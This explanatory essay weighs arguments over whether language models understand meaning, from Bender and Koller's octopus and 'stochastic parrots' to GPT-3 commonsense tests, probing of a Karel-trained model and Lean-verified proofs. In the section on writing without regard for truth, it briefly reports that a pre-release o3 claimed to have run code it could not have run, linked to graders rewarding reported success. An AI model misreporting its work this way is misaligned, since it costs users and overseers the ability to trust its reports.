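Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation *M* between form and something outside language:

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of things a speaker might want to convey, and *M* contains the pairs that belong together. Understanding an expression means recovering what the speaker wanted to convey. The argument's premises are that a language model's training text contains only expressions and that expressions alone do not carry enough information to work out the pairs. If both are true, more text will not help.

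Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, since it has never connected the words with sticks or bears. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model generated, "You're not going to get away with this!"

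If the argument is right, a model will manage routine exchanges but fail when the answer depends on how things behave in a new situation. Bender and Koller similarly predict that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the programs do, could not work out a program's output.

They concede that such code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a model could conceivably learn meaning from these, but only if its developers equipped it to recognize and interpret the tests. They also exempt models trained on tasks that supply more than form. Their argument therefore applies mainly to pretraining on text, and at most partly to an assistant also trained on images, human ratings and the results of running code.

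Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, build on this argument. People in a conversation share background knowledge and keep track of what the other person thinks and intends. A language model's training includes none of this, so they conclude that its text reflects no intention, no model of the reader and no model of the world. They call such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it strings together pieces of language according to how those pieces tend to combine. They argue that any coherence comes from the reader, who is used to text that somebody meant. This fits the finding that longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

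They also expect high scores on tests of understanding to fall once researchers remove cues that help a model guess. Bender and Koller cite BERT, an early Google model that did surprisingly well on a test about arguments. Its score dropped to chance when researchers added versions of the original questions with one part negated.

### GPT-3 and the grape juice

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued from examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 continued short stories. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court.

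Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". On their account, it wrote about death because similar sentences often lead up to a poisoning, without assessing whether grape juice is safe. But when they rephrased the story as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, GPT-3 chose correctly. An optimist could say that it had the knowledge all along, but Marcus and Davis replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

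Marcus and Davis published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). GPT-3 succeeded in 71, failed in 70 and gave flawed answers in 16. These numbers do not measure how often it failed in general, because Marcus and Davis designed the tests to be hard and left out those that a game running on GPT-3 had answered sensibly.

The blogger Scott Alexander later tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version and got four correct answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not decline. When they reran 80 examples, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, although the wrong answers were less bizarre. The old version had also correctly answered how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, but the new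 version got this wrong.

Marcus and Davis expected more data to make models more fluent without making them trustworthy, and the 2022 results supported that prediction. But by late 2026, the best models answered nearly all the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try, although its designers had selected questions that earlier models got wrong. By then, developers had added much more than text, including reinforcement learning and written reasoning. The improvement shows that systems built on language models can overcome most failures of this kind, but not that more text alone would have been enough.

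### Writing without regard for truth

Marcus and Davis also called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had defined a bullshitter as someone who does not care what is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) soon applied Frankfurt's idea to GPT-3, and in 2024 a group of philosophers developed it into a full argument about ChatGPT.

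"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it cannot intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. On this view, even its true statements are bullshit. The paper also objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests faulty perception, which better information could correct.

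*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* questions whether Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies to language models. *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025) argues that the bullshit critique has implausible implications and that its rhetoric undermines efforts in education to reduce harm from these tools.

A simpler objection is that a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, even though the thermometer has no intentions and does not care about truth. Users need to know whether a model's statements depend on the facts in a similar way, and researchers can measure this. The statements do depend on the facts to some extent. Features for known names help determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question, and GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The philosophers also wrote that attempts to fix chatbots by connecting them to real sources had failed. Web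 search later made Claude Opus 4.5 cite far fewer nonexistent sources, though many of its claims still lacked support.

Their description fits better when training rewards the appearance of success. The pre-release version of o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop, which it could not have done. If a model learns to report success because graders reward it, its statements depend on what a grader will accept rather than on what happened.

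### Separating language from thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) takes a middle position. It distinguishes formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Choosing "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" requires formal competence. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowing facts, following a story and working out what other people think.

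The distinction comes from research on the brain. Certain areas respond when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer programs. Some people who have lost almost all language through brain damage can still do arithmetic and play chess.

Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had largely mastered formal competence in English but that their functional competence was patchy. They found hallucinations unsurprising, since pretraining rewards plausible text whether or not it is true. They thought models could achieve functional competence, but expected this to require specialized training or additional modules, such as a calculator. This prediction has held up well. GPT-2 already wrote grammatical English, while much of the later progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning, writing out intermediate steps, and using tools.

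The link to the brain is more controversial. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that even if language and thought use separate brain mechanisms, this does not show that they develop separately in a person. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on debates about understanding, considers the distinction useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain.

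In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the same division inside five models. For each of five formal and five functional tasks, they identified a circuit, a small part of the network that can still do the task when the activity everywhere else comes from a different, misleading prompt. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other. The models therefore had no single language area like the one in the brain. However, circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, which suggests some separation.

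### Where code fits

The distinction is harder to apply to code. The rules for brackets and indentation are clearly formal, and `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` follows them all. It is less clear whether knowing that the function does not exist is part of knowing the language. Mahowald and colleagues count it as formal competence to know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. Like "blick", `read_jsonl` is a possible name, but the library's developers have not used it. A reader can often guess what a new English word means, but Python raises an error when code calls a function that does not exist. Knowing a library's function names therefore also means knowing facts that can change with every release.

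Form and meaning are also more closely tied in code than in ordinary language. Python's rules determine what `add(1)` returns, whatever the programmer intended. Bender and Koller themselves define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, so text that records enough inputs and outputs could provide evidence of what code means. It would not show whether a program does what its user wanted, because that depends on the user's intention.

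Mahowald and colleagues would class tracing a program as a functional skill, because people use brain areas involved in reasoning when they read code. This view gets some support from tests in which extra training made WizardCoder much better at writing code but not significantly better at predicting a program's output.

### A model trained on robot programs

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested whether a model can learn what programs do just by predicting text. They used part of Karel, a teaching language whose commands make a robot on a grid move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers.

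Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one from five starting grids. Each training example listed the starting and final grids, followed by the program, but left out the grids in between. They then trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch to predict the next token. When they gave it new pairs of starting and final grids, it wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

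To test whether the model kept track of the robot as it wrote, they trained probes on the model's hidden states to identify the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it was facing an obstacle. The best probe averaged 82.3% accuracy. During the second half of training, the probes became more accurate as the model wrote correct programs more often.

But the hidden states might have contained only the starting grids and a list of commands, and the probe might have learned to calculate the robot's position from them. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. In one version, they swapped left and right turns. In the other, they reassigned every command, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward and `move` turned it left. They traced the same programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes on the same hidden states. A plain list of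 commands should be as easy to interpret under the new meanings as under the original ones.

| Type of probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the changed meanings, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about what the robot is really doing. The size of the effect is less certain. When all the commands are reassigned, each one turns or moves the robot, whereas the real marker commands do neither. The robot's direction therefore changes more often, which may make it harder to track. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but it lowered the best probe's score by only 1.7 points. The prompt also includes the final grids, which show where a correct program leaves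 the robot under the true meanings. This may have given the original probes an advantage.

Finding information in a model with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jin and Rinard cite an experiment on the board game Othello that comes closer to showing this. Researchers changed a model's internal representation of the board, and the model then produced moves consistent with the changed board.

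The Karel result contradicts part of what Bender and Koller wrote about unit tests, because the model apparently learned to interpret inputs and outputs by predicting text, without having been equipped to do so. It does not contradict their claim about code without inputs or outputs, because every training example included both. The programs also had no loops or conditions, so they were much simpler than most real software. But real training text is not pure form either, since programming tutorials and forum posts often show what code prints.

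### Proofs that a computer can check

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

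A month earlier, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) had reported that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For example, the proofs for a RISC-V chip library show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Experts had previously spent 20 person-years verifying one operating system kernel, seL4.

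A proof checker such as Lean supplies grounding. It rejects a line that cites a nonexistent theorem, much as Python stops at `read_jsonl`. It also rejects the use of a real theorem if the proof does not establish the conditions the theorem requires, so it catches wrong inferences as well as invented names. But it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what people wanted to prove, so someone has to do that separately. A proof that a library has no memory errors also does not show that its calculations are right.

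Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Without a checker, the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.8<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 70,000. If a checker such as Lean rejects each wrong step and the model retries until it gets the step right, it needs about 63 attempts on average to complete all 50. A finished Lean proof therefore shows little about how often the model was wrong along the way, because the model may have invented many theorems that never reached the final version.

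However, a checker can confirm that a step is valid but can't find the steps that lead to a proof, and the training text contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. Alpöge supplied some of the direction, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Lean guarantees that the proof is correct, but Claude did much of the search for useful steps.

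This is very hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn only which words go together. The security proofs are further evidence against that claim, because they require reasoning about what a program will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Models can also do some of this reasoning without a checker. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted most outputs of long program runs without running the code.

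### What the errors can settle

An invented function is fairly weak evidence of a lack of understanding. A programmer who writes `read_jsonl` from memory may know what a JSON Lines file is and have forgotten only how pandas loads it. A better test is to supply the missing fact and see whether the model can then do the task. In *NovelAPIBench*, a small model that had solved almost none of the tasks involving unfamiliar functions solved most of them once it had the documentation. Some of the documentation may have been easy to copy, but the model still had to apply it to the task.

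Errors are stronger evidence of a lack of understanding when the model had the knowledge it needed. In TrapQA, models often chose the wrong scientist although they could state both of the facts they needed, and in the study of "potemkin understanding", models misapplied concepts they had just defined. These errors suggest that fluent writing, or even a brilliant proof, is not enough to infer general competence. They support the claim that models use their knowledge unreliably, but they do not show that models understand nothing, since people also misapply rules they can state.

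Other parts of the dispute depend on the definition of understanding. Bender and Koller write that if translation programs trained only on separate texts in each language became as accurate as those trained on matched translations, then accurate translation would not require understanding. If a program proved the Riemann hypothesis, someone could likewise say that proving it does not require understanding. Lean already checks proofs by following rules for symbols, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers.

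If understanding means recovering a speaker's intention and connecting words to things in the world, a mathematical proof cannot establish it. If it means tracking what a text describes and using that information to solve new problems, current models have some understanding. A teacher might ask whether a student can apply an idea reliably when the details change. By that standard, understanding is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. *Humanity's First Exam* does so with scores for whole question sets, though only on tasks that most people find easy.
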